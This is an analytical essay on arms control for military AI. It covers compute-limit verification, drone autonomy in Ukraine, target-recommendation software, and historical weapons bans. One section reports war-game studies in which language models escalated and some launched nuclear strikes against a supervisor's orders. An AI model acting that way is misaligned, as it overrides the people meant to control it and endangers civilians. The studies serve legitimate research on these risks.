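| Sales and customs records | Who buys chips | Smuggled or home-made chips | Available but incomplete |
| Location reports from chips | Moves to another country | Chips without the feature | Early products |
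| Snapshots and attached monitors | Forbidden training at known sites | Secret sites, tampering | Needs research and testing |
| Inspections and embedded evaluators | Whether staff follow the rules | Sites and projects kept from them | Starting at American companies, not between rivals |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Possible now, but unreliable |

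Nvidia, the leading chip designer, said in late 2025 that it had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. Because such software would help the United States enforce its export controls, China may be reluctant to accept it as part of a shared limit.

The time needed to detect cheating would depend on the method. A very large data centre usually takes more than a year to build, so satellites would probably reveal it before training began. A three-month training run at a known site could start and finish between inspections six months apart. Snapshots would still expose it, but by then its owner could have copied the finished model. Inspectors would therefore need to read the snapshots every few weeks, or remotely.

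A small secret site could stay hidden for years. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. A whistleblower can reveal what satellites miss, but governments can't count on one coming forward.

Small sites will also become more useful. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 12,500 in two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the size at which inspections begin, and each reduction would subject more ordinary businesses to inspection and move the technology further into Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

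Inspections would expose the United States and China unequally. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to The Korea Times. American companies would have to open more sites and would risk losing more secrets. China might fear revealing how few good chips it has. The British Admiralty had a similar concern in 1932, when it opposed arms inspections partly because its stocks had run dangerously low.

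Amodei's speed limits would be harder to check than a cap on chips. A data centre uses the same power whether people or AI systems design the experiments it runs. Only insiders with access to the research could tell the difference, so these limits would depend almost entirely on evaluators and whistleblowers.

### Rules that last without inspection

Some limits last even though nobody checks them. Gubrud and Altmann list bans on expanding bullets, weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect, and blinding lasers. None of these bans has compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. The strict view that no unchecked limit can last is therefore wrong.

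Coe and Vaynman's model helps explain the exceptions, because a state that would gain little from cheating needs little monitoring. In the earlier example, if the secret weapon were worth 15 instead of 30, cheating would not be worthwhile even if the rival had no chance of detecting it early. States may likewise have little to gain from breaking a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. But limits without inspections are risky when a government sees more to gain from cheating, as the Soviet Union's secret breach of the uninspected Biological Weapons Convention shows.

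Some violations are also visible in the injuries they cause. A surgeon can recognise the wound from an expanding bullet, and blinded soldiers would be hard to hide. But a person killed by an autonomous drone looks no different from one killed by a drone with an operator. Wreckage may still provide evidence. Ukrainian intelligence identified the computer inside the V2U drone, which suggests that armies learn a good deal from crashed enemy drones.

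Trials could show how well the proposed checks work. Engineers could spend a year trying to forge Gubrud and Altmann's records. Officials could hide a forbidden training run in one of 20 cooperating data centres, then measure how long inspectors take to find it and how many unrelated secrets they learn while searching. Altmann mentions a precedent, the UK-Norway Initiative, in which the two countries practised checking that a mock nuclear warhead had been dismantled. Limits on large-scale training would look much more practical if inspectors found the hidden run within weeks and learned nothing about other customers' models. If the search took a year, such limits would suit only rivals who saw little to gain from cheating.

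Trials can't show how strongly armies would be tempted to cheat. A rule on human control would need little checking if human operators put an army at almost no disadvantage in battle, but a great deal if an army without them would win.

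## Whether human control costs a military advantage

A person who must approve each attack is slower than a machine, and may be unable to reach a drone if the enemy jams the radio link. Supporters of automation think such delays lose battles. Supporters of human control reply that a mistaken attack, or one that nobody can stop, can also lose a battle.

A shared limit would slow both armies, so a government considering one should ask how much it would lose if it kept the rule and its rival secretly broke it. This loss is the temptation to cheat in the payoff model described earlier. It would be small for some decisions and large for others.

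### Why faster machines might win

The American fighter pilot John Boyd taught that fighting is a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster forces its enemy to respond to a situation that has already changed. Elsa Kania reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some Chinese military writers expect a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human thought.

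Human control is most clearly a disadvantage in defence against a swarm. Suppose 40 drones appear five kilometres from a ship and fly towards it at 50 metres a second, arriving in 100 seconds. If an operator must approve every shot and needs five seconds each time, she can approve only 20, and at least half the drones will get through. A second operator could approve the other 20 shots, but the attacker could then send 80 drones.

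The crew would do much better if the captain could give one approval for the gun to fire for ten minutes at anything flying in from the sea. A person would still decide when and where the gun fires by itself. The military disadvantage of human control in this case depends mostly on whether the rule requires approval for each shot or for a period of firing.

Autonomy also saves labour. Ukraine sees it as a way for its smaller army to hold off Russia, because each operator would have fewer decisions to make and might run several drones at once, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. A rule requiring human control could therefore hurt an army short of soldiers more than one with plenty of operators, even if both sides kept it.

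### Why control can be worth the delay

Faster decisions help only if they are correct. In 2003, a Patriot battery responded quickly to a missile that did not exist and shot down an American F-18. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026) worries about drones that fly 200 kilometres on their own, because an error along the way could turn one against friendly troops or civilians. He doesn't expect operators to disappear in the short or medium term.

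Two automated forces could also escalate a clash before anyone understood it. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre compares this danger to automated share trading. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. A stock exchange can halt trading, but nobody has the authority to halt a battle between two countries' drones. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. It was a single game, so it shows how this could happen but not how likely it is.

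Commanders also need to be able to change their minds. Suppose two governments agree on a ceasefire from noon, but one of them launched 30 drones at 11:50, programmed to hunt for targets for an hour. If the drones can't receive a recall signal, that government will break the ceasefire, and its enemy may not believe the explanation.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The best evidence that human control is a military disadvantage comes from Ukraine, where both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* (January 2026) describes an attack on a Russian drone team hiding in warehouses near the village of Borysivka. Jamming had already brought down two other pilots' ordinary drones. A third pilot sent a Bumblebee, a small drone with automatic guidance. His navigator checked the warehouse against a map, and the pilot locked onto it and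 handed control to the software. The drone lost contact near the ground but still hit the wall.

Many Ukrainian drones now use this kind of "target lock". A former operator quoted by Dnes.bg says it helps even without jamming, because a steep dive can break a drone's satellite connection. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms* (September 2026), gives another example, from November 2025, in which a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian tank that a person had chosen, even though the drone's link had failed.

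Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that automatic guidance could raise a drone's success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Such figures come from people involved in the war, not from controlled trials, and pilots may save the better drones for easier targets. But even a much smaller improvement would matter to an army that needs several drones to destroy one vehicle.

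This evidence supports automatic guidance much more than automatic choice of targets. A rule requiring a person to choose every target would still allow the Bumblebee attack. Gubrud and Altmann's stricter rule, which requires the weapon to be in contact with its operator when it attacks, would forbid it. Under that rule, the army would lose most of the benefit Bondar describes, but it could call off an attack if a child walked into view in the last few seconds.

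Armies can also beat jamming without giving up control. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a long, thin fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the pilot's commands, so radio jamming can't block them. But it also limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it is only a partial substitute for autonomy.

### How much full autonomy has been confirmed

The best-documented killing by a drone that chose its own target happened in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that Russian operators sent the drone to a particular gas station and its software picked the final target. Its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get around a building, exploded nearby and killed three people.

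Investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. The drones had no antennas for remote control and carried an Nvidia minicomputer, and unencrypted data on a recovered module showed what kinds of object the software had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* reports that Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The investigators worked for one side in the war, but their findings are much better evidence than a manufacturer's claim.

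Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, calls the drone fully autonomous, while McAuliffe calls it partially autonomous. The classification depends on whether the target was the gas station, which people chose, or the propane tank, which software chose. The attack is weak evidence that autonomy gives an advantage, since the drone missed.

Other claims are harder to confirm:

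- A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a data link the year before. It did not establish that a drone had killed anyone while operating by itself.
- A Ukrainian drone developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had found and killed soldiers in a test about two years earlier, according to Glavnoe's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (2026). He has a commercial interest in the technology.
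- Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that a drone able to choose its own targets had taken part in strikes on Crimea, but that Ukraine was not mass-producing it, McAuliffe writes.
- Some of Russia's V2U drones from late 2025 had no external communications hardware, which strongly suggests that nobody could control them after launch. It doesn't show how well they chose their targets.

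Even activists who want a ban say there has been no widespread rollout, Africanews reported in November 2026. McAuliffe says there are no reliable numbers, but that drones with any kind of AI guidance seem to be a small share of the millions both sides have used. Human pilots still caused most of the casualties from drones when VTC News published its account. Armies have shown that a drone can choose a target without a person, but they have not yet shown that an army using such drones beats one that keeps people in charge.

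### Target recommendations in Gaza and Iran

When software recommends targets, a person can always review the recommendation, and the only disadvantage is the time it takes. The most detailed account of such software is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that early in the war a reviewer might spend about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called the system a database and said analysts examined each target independently.

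The six officers took part, so their accounts deserve serious weight, but outsiders can't check them against military records. If the accounts are right, the short reviews probably weren't militarily necessary. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a different system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, up from about 50 a year before. Three analysts working eight-hour shifts could spend ten minutes on each of 100 targets, and 25 analysts could spend two hours on each. The large gain in speed came from finding targets, so the army could have reviewed them properly and kept most of that gain.

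A longer review is a greater military disadvantage when the target is about to move. A suspected militant may leave a building within minutes, and a missile launcher may fire and drive away. An analyst can't always check in advance, because the important question may be who else is in the building now.

There is less evidence from Iran. Klare reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System, which is targeting software, in the 2026 air campaign. The report doesn't show how long officers spent checking the software's recommendations, how many were wrong, or whether a slower review would have let Iranian launchers escape. The public evidence from the campaign doesn't prove that AI wins wars or that it can't be used safely.

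### Language models in war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated what happens when language models, the technology behind chatbots, make military decisions. In each simulation, the same model controlled eight imaginary countries. On each of 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models and ran each of three scenarios ten times per model.

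All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant calming trend. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-4 never launched a nuclear attack, and such attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions. They made up about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

The tendency to escalate is fairly easy to change. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model. An instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting cut the model's average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But if a short instruction can make a model more peaceful, a commander's instructions could probably make it more aggressive.

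*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played a simulated crisis near Taiwan in 48 teams. The models played the same game separately. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more violent. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon help with targeting. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which suggests that they may be poor at predicting what a particular enemy would do.

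These studies used models that companies have since replaced. Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025 and found similar risks, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). In the tests, some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't solve the problem.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 329 turns in all. Each side announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could be different. In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly made its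 action more extreme.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one. These results may not show that restraint is a disadvantage in a real war, because Payne designed the game and its rules for winning. A real government that won territory through a nuclear strike might lose its allies or its capital.

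Two studies from August 2026 show how much experimental design matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to choose the last move in a board game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent couldn't retaliate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions, including 76 crisis scenarios written by experts. All three 2026 experiments included GPT-5.2.

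| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Fight a nuclear-armed rival over many turns | At least tactical use in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move against a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

A game with many turns offers many chances to use a weapon, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But no single rate can be taken as the model's real inclination to start a nuclear war. Even the language a model reasons in can change its launch rate. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 93% to 37% when Touchent told it to reason in Japanese instead of English.

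The models in Jensen and colleagues' study were also inconsistent. The researchers put each crisis question to a model five times and got the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24% of them, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. Human experts might disagree too, but the researchers did not test any.

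A simulation can't show how a president would use a model's advice with real cities at stake, or whether an adviser would catch the model's mistakes. None of these experiments compared a force under human control with an otherwise identical force without it, so they don't measure how much human control weakens a force in battle. They do give good reasons not to let current models decide on war by themselves.

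### When the public thinks a rival has the weapons

Voters' views of autonomous weapons also depend on what they think rivals are doing. Michael Horowitz tested this in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), with two survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. Earlier polls, which asked about the weapons without any context, had found widespread opposition. When Horowitz told people that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, support for the United States doing the same rose significantly. People were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops.

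So a government that keeps people in control may lose public support before it suffers any military disadvantage, if the public believes that a rival has stopped doing so. The finding is ten years old and covers only Americans, who had not yet seen the drone war in Ukraine. It also supports the case for shared limits, because convincing evidence that the rival was following the rule would remove one reason for supporting autonomous weapons.

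### The cost at each level of decision

The table gives a rough judgement of what an army would lose by keeping human control while its rival did not.

| Decision | Time for a person to decide | Likely cost of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a war | Usually days or more | Almost none |
| Using nuclear weapons | Minutes, or longer if the state's forces can survive an attack | Small for a state that can still retaliate |
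| Striking fixed targets | Hours or days | Mostly staff time |
| Striking targets that move | Minutes | Disputed |
| Guiding a drone to a target that a person chose | Seconds | Small if the drone may finish the attack alone |
| Hunting for targets through jamming | None once contact is lost | High, unless a cable or another link works |
| Stopping missiles and swarms | Seconds | High if a person must approve each shot |

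Before starting a war, a government normally spends days or weeks moving forces and talking to allies, so saving an hour on the final decision would gain it very little. The ban Scott Bessent described on autonomy in "major military actions" would therefore sacrifice little military advantage in decisions to start a war.

Nuclear decisions can be much more rushed, but mistakes are also far worse. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, which had been caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds into the satellites' sensors. States that fear losing all their missiles in a first strike are probably the least likely to keep promises to leave room for that kind of doubt.

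Human control is the greatest military disadvantage when an army has no time or no radio contact. In these cases, rules could let a person set limits in advance, such as letting a ship's gun fire without further approval for only ten minutes. This works well at sea, where there are few civilians, but less well for a drone sent to attack trucks behind enemy lines. An ambulance may look much like an army truck, and a drone restricted to areas without civilians might find few targets.

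The dispute is mainly about mobile targets and jammed drones, and trials could settle much of it. An army could fly identical drones under identical jamming, with a person choosing the target in half the flights and software choosing it in the other half. Distinguishing a 60% hit rate from a 50% one would take roughly 400 flights of each kind. Wrongful attacks are rarer, so distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate would take about 2,300 flights of each kind. Those flights would take place on a test range with dummy buses and ambulances among the targets. The Bumblebee's maker says the drone had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025, so Ukraine may already have useful data on hits. It has good reasons not to publish them during a war.

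A similar trial could measure the value of reviewing recommendations. Officers would get a list of targets that included known mistakes, with 20 seconds to check each target in some sessions and ten minutes in others. The researchers would count how many mistakes the officers caught and how many real targets would have escaped during the review. If officers caught most of the mistakes in the ten-minute sessions and few real targets would have escaped, armies could adopt the longer review without waiting for a treaty.

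## Which earlier limits on weapons rivals kept, and which they broke

In 1097 Pope Urban II forbade the use of crossbows against Christians. A church council repeated the ban in 1139, but armies used crossbows widely by the end of that century because they let a barely trained soldier kill an armoured knight. Bans on useful weapons have often been broken, though not always.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth compare attempts to limit weapons from antiquity to the present. They call a limit successful if it changes what states do, even if only for a time and with some violations. In their view, states want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, but usefulness matters most. A limit is more likely to last if the line is clear, armies can obey it in practice, rivals can see whether others are obeying, and only a few states have to agree.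 They argue that during a war, fear that the enemy will retaliate in kind restrains armies far more than world opinion does.

### Bombing and submarines

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or similar new craft for five years. William Crozier, an American delegate, had suggested the time limit because balloons might one day be accurate enough to shorten battles and spare civilians. The United States now makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Nobody seems to have broken the ban during those five years, but hardly any army could have. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign, and an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane over Libya in 1911.

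In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany each promised not to bomb civilians if their enemies held back too, but Germany bombed Warsaw that same month. Scharre and Lamberth say Hitler at first spared British cities because he feared retaliation. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and within two weeks Germany was bombing London deliberately.

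The promise was also hard to keep. A British study in 1941 found that only about one in three bomber crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. An air force that inaccurate could either bomb whole cities or not bomb at all. Wrage, in *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms*, recalls a joke among American crews that they could hit any city as long as it was big enough. By the 1990s a crew could hit one floor of a building, which made it much easier to obey a rule against bombing civilians.

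The submarine rules were clearer than the bombing rules but failed just as badly. Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States accepted a 1936 protocol that barred a submarine from sinking a merchant ship before putting everyone aboard somewhere safe, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Lifeboats on the open sea did not count as safe. A typical German submarine carried about 45 men and had no room for a merchant crew of 40, and surfacing was as dangerous as it had been in the First World War.

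Germany abandoned the submarine rules in stages during the first year of the Second World War. The United States had entered the First World War largely because German submarines were sinking ships without warning, but it ordered its navy to do the same to Japanese ships within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost. At Nuremberg, the judges did not base German admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the rules, partly because American admiral Chester Nimitz had testified that his own submarines fought the same way.

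Everyone could see the violations, but the threat of retaliation was weak because one side had less to lose than the other. Britain depended on imports, while the Royal Navy had already driven most German merchant ships off the oceans, so British submarines had few to sink in return. Japan needed foreign oil, while the United States could meet its own fuel needs.

### Gas

The 1899 conference also banned projectiles that spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released gas from cylinders instead, and by the end of the war gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning any use of gas in war. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the ban would stop binding them if an enemy broke it.

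Germany and its main European enemies did not wage gas warfare against each other in the Second World War, though both sides had large stocks. Germany's leaders were murdering prisoners with gas in their camps, so moral horror can hardly explain why they spared Allied soldiers.

The best evidence that fear of retaliation limited the use of gas comes from governments that used it against some enemies but not others. Japan used gas repeatedly in China, but not in its campaigns against the Americans. Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers in the 1980s, but not the American-led coalition that attacked it in 1991. Syria's government later used gas on its own people. In each case the victims had little or no means of retaliating in kind.

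Rivals no longer agree about who has broken the ban on chemical weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 161 to 9 to condemn their use since 2012 in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Britain, with China and Russia voting against, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Inspectors had verified the destruction of 27 production facilities in Syria but still could not confirm that its declaration was complete.

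### Biological weapons and blinding lasers

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its secret biological weapons programme after signing it. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

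The treaty had been in force for 14 years when Pasechnik defected. In the first version of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a government that discounts each coming year by 5% gains by cheating if it expects to go undetected for that long. The Soviet Union also ran little risk of retaliation with biological weapons, because the United States had given up its own before the treaty. But Soviet officials apparently doubted this and thought the Americans were cheating too, so the ban, which had no inspections, also failed to reassure them that the United States was complying.

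The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspections either, yet it has held so far, and China, Russia and the United States have all joined it. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind an enemy briefly and give much the same advantage in battle. Scharre and Lamberth add that defining the weapon by its purpose was wise, because drafters who rely on technical details tend to guess wrong about how a new technology will develop. For example, a ban on gas shells still allowed gas cylinders.

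### Nuclear ceilings and the Shenzhen declaration

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their most powerful weapons while each was still preparing to destroy the other. The first ceilings, in 1972, covered missile launchers but not warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each missile. Later treaties counted warheads too. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. (Outside estimates of deployed warheads ran higher, partly because the treaty counted a bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.)

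These ceilings let each side keep what it most valued. A state with 1,550 warheads can still destroy its rival, and another 100 would add little. A state that cheated would have needed many extra missiles to gain a real advantage, and satellites and inspectors would probably have noticed them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest widely used systems for checking nuclear treaties have had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems have.

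The limits depended on politics as well as inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Nine months later, on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for their countries' first three-way summit. In a four-point declaration, they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other three points cover UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court.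 The declaration contains no ceiling or timetable and does not mention AI.

The sentence on nuclear war comes from Ronald Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address, and Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it together in Geneva the next year, as Ozimek (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. Real cuts followed the 1985 statement, but the five main nuclear powers repeated the sentence in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began to hint at using nuclear weapons. The words alone are therefore a poor guide to what comes next. Putin said that the Shenzhen declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

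Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept a limit, because it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China says the other two should make large cuts first. An equal ceiling at New START's level would let China deploy more than twice as many warheads as it now owns, which Washington is unlikely to welcome. A freeze would keep China's arsenal permanently smaller than the other two.

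Adding a third country makes parity harder. With two rivals, equal numbers can satisfy both. But if the United States wants at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on at least as many as the United States, both can be satisfied only if China has none. One of the three would have to change its idea of what is enough before they could agree on a ceiling.

Smaller measures are more likely in the meantime. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers. These would be the natural place to discuss AI in missile-warning systems, a subject on which Russia, unlike the other two, has made no promise about human control.

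### Mines on Russia's border

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect that December, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Ukraine said in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not allow suspension. In March 2025, Lithuania also became the first country to leave the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

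Russia belongs to neither treaty and has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine. The treaties bind their members even when an enemy has not joined. By contrast, countries that reserved the right to answer gas with gas could threaten retaliation without breaking the Geneva Protocol. An unconditional ban is better for civilians, who step on mines regardless of which side laid them first, but it is hardest on the countries with the most dangerous neighbours. Until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many members probably thought they would never need mines again.

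The five countries gave the required six months' notice and left openly, so they did not cheat. The threat from Russia can't be the whole explanation, because Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, though its border is much shorter than Finland's.

### Mirror bacteria

A limit should be easiest to keep when breaking it would harm even the side that broke it. Mirror-image bacteria may soon test this. Living things build proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and DNA from "right-handed" sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. Nobody can make one yet, and the group thought it would take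 at least a decade. Adamala had worked towards mirror cells herself but stopped.

A government that released mirror bacteria would endanger its own people and farms, and it could not undo the release. It could gain only if it had first secretly protected its whole population and food supply. In the terms used earlier, this looks like a stag hunt in which a hunter who leaves to catch the hare might die. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making mirror bacteria as a weapon, but it does not forbid civilian research that leads towards them.

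Even for mirror life, it is hard to decide where research should stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, which cells use to build proteins, could help companies make drugs that last longer in the body, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Scientists disagree about whether to stop before or after building one. A state might also fund the research because it suspects a rival of doing so, even though neither has any use for the result. If governments can't agree on a limit in this case, they are unlikely to agree on one for weapons that would help them win wars.

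### The cases side by side

| Limit | How useful was the weapon? | Was the line clear? | Could the enemy answer in kind? | Could it see cheating? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from the air | Very, once aircraft improved | For balloons, but not for cities | Yes | Yes | States let the ban lapse, then bombed cities |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Very | Yes | Not equally | Yes | Germany and the United States abandoned it |
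| Biological weapons | Disputed | Yes for weapons, less so for research | Not once the United States had disarmed | Rarely | The Soviet Union cheated in secret |
| Gas between the main European enemies | Moderately | Yes, after 1925 | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Gas against weaker enemies | Moderately | Yes, after 1925 | No | Usually | Japan, Iraq and Syria broke it |
| Blinding lasers | Slightly, given dazzlers | Yes | Yes | Probably, from injuries | Has held so far |
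| US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear ceilings | Extra warheads added little | Yes | Yes | Yes, for large violations | Mostly held until they lapsed |
| Anti-personnel mines | Disputed, but more valued since 2022 | Yes | Not lawfully, for members | Yes | Most members stayed, but five bordering Russia left |

No column predicts every result. The submarine rules collapsed even though they were clear and violations were obvious. Usefulness predicts the results best, since the limits on the two weapons that seemed most likely to win a war both failed. But it doesn't explain why Japan used gas against Chinese soldiers and held back against Americans, when gas was about as useful against both.

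### Why some limits hold

Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, compared submarine warfare, bombing and gas in the Second World War. He rated each rule by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely governments accepted it. The submarine rules scored well but still failed. Legro found that each armed service's culture, meaning its habits and beliefs, predicted restraint better than these ratings did. British admirals saw submarines as helpers for the battle fleet and were slow to attack merchant ships, while German submariners wanted to attack trade. The Royal Air Force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland. The German army prized fast offensives, which gas would have slowed down.

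The American order to wage unrestricted submarine warfare after Pearl Harbor fits this theory poorly. The US Navy had trained its submarine captains mainly to attack warships, but it changed their orders in an afternoon. Culture may better explain what followed, since many captains proved too cautious and the navy replaced them.

A different explanation is that some weapons become taboo. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), ask why fear of retaliation should have prevented gas attacks when it did not prevent firebombing, which was also horrible. They point out that the United States did not gas Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, even though gas would have worked well there and Japan could not have retaliated. It also did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, although it had far more of them than the Soviet Union. They argue that decades of public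 revulsion had set gas apart from other weapons and kept armies from preparing to use it, so it was not ready when they might have wanted it.

The Pacific war is weaker evidence for a taboo on gas than it looks, because until Germany surrendered in May 1945, gas attacks on Japanese troops might have led to gas attacks in Europe, and American planners did consider using gas in the invasion of Japan. But taboos do help to explain why, in many later wars, strong armies that had gas did not use it against enemies that could not retaliate in kind.

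Morrow, in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), tested the role of retaliation statistically across twentieth-century wars. When both sides had ratified a treaty, each was more likely to respond to the other's violations in kind, which gave both a reason to comply. Democracies that ratified a treaty were also more likely to obey it, but ratification did not change how non-democracies behaved. Scharre and Lamberth, by contrast, think that an agreement's legal status has had little or no effect on its success. Morrow's evidence is more systematic. It gives some reason to expect the United States to obey a treaty it ratifies, but less reason to expect this of China and Russia, whose ratification would matter mainly by making retaliation easier to justify.

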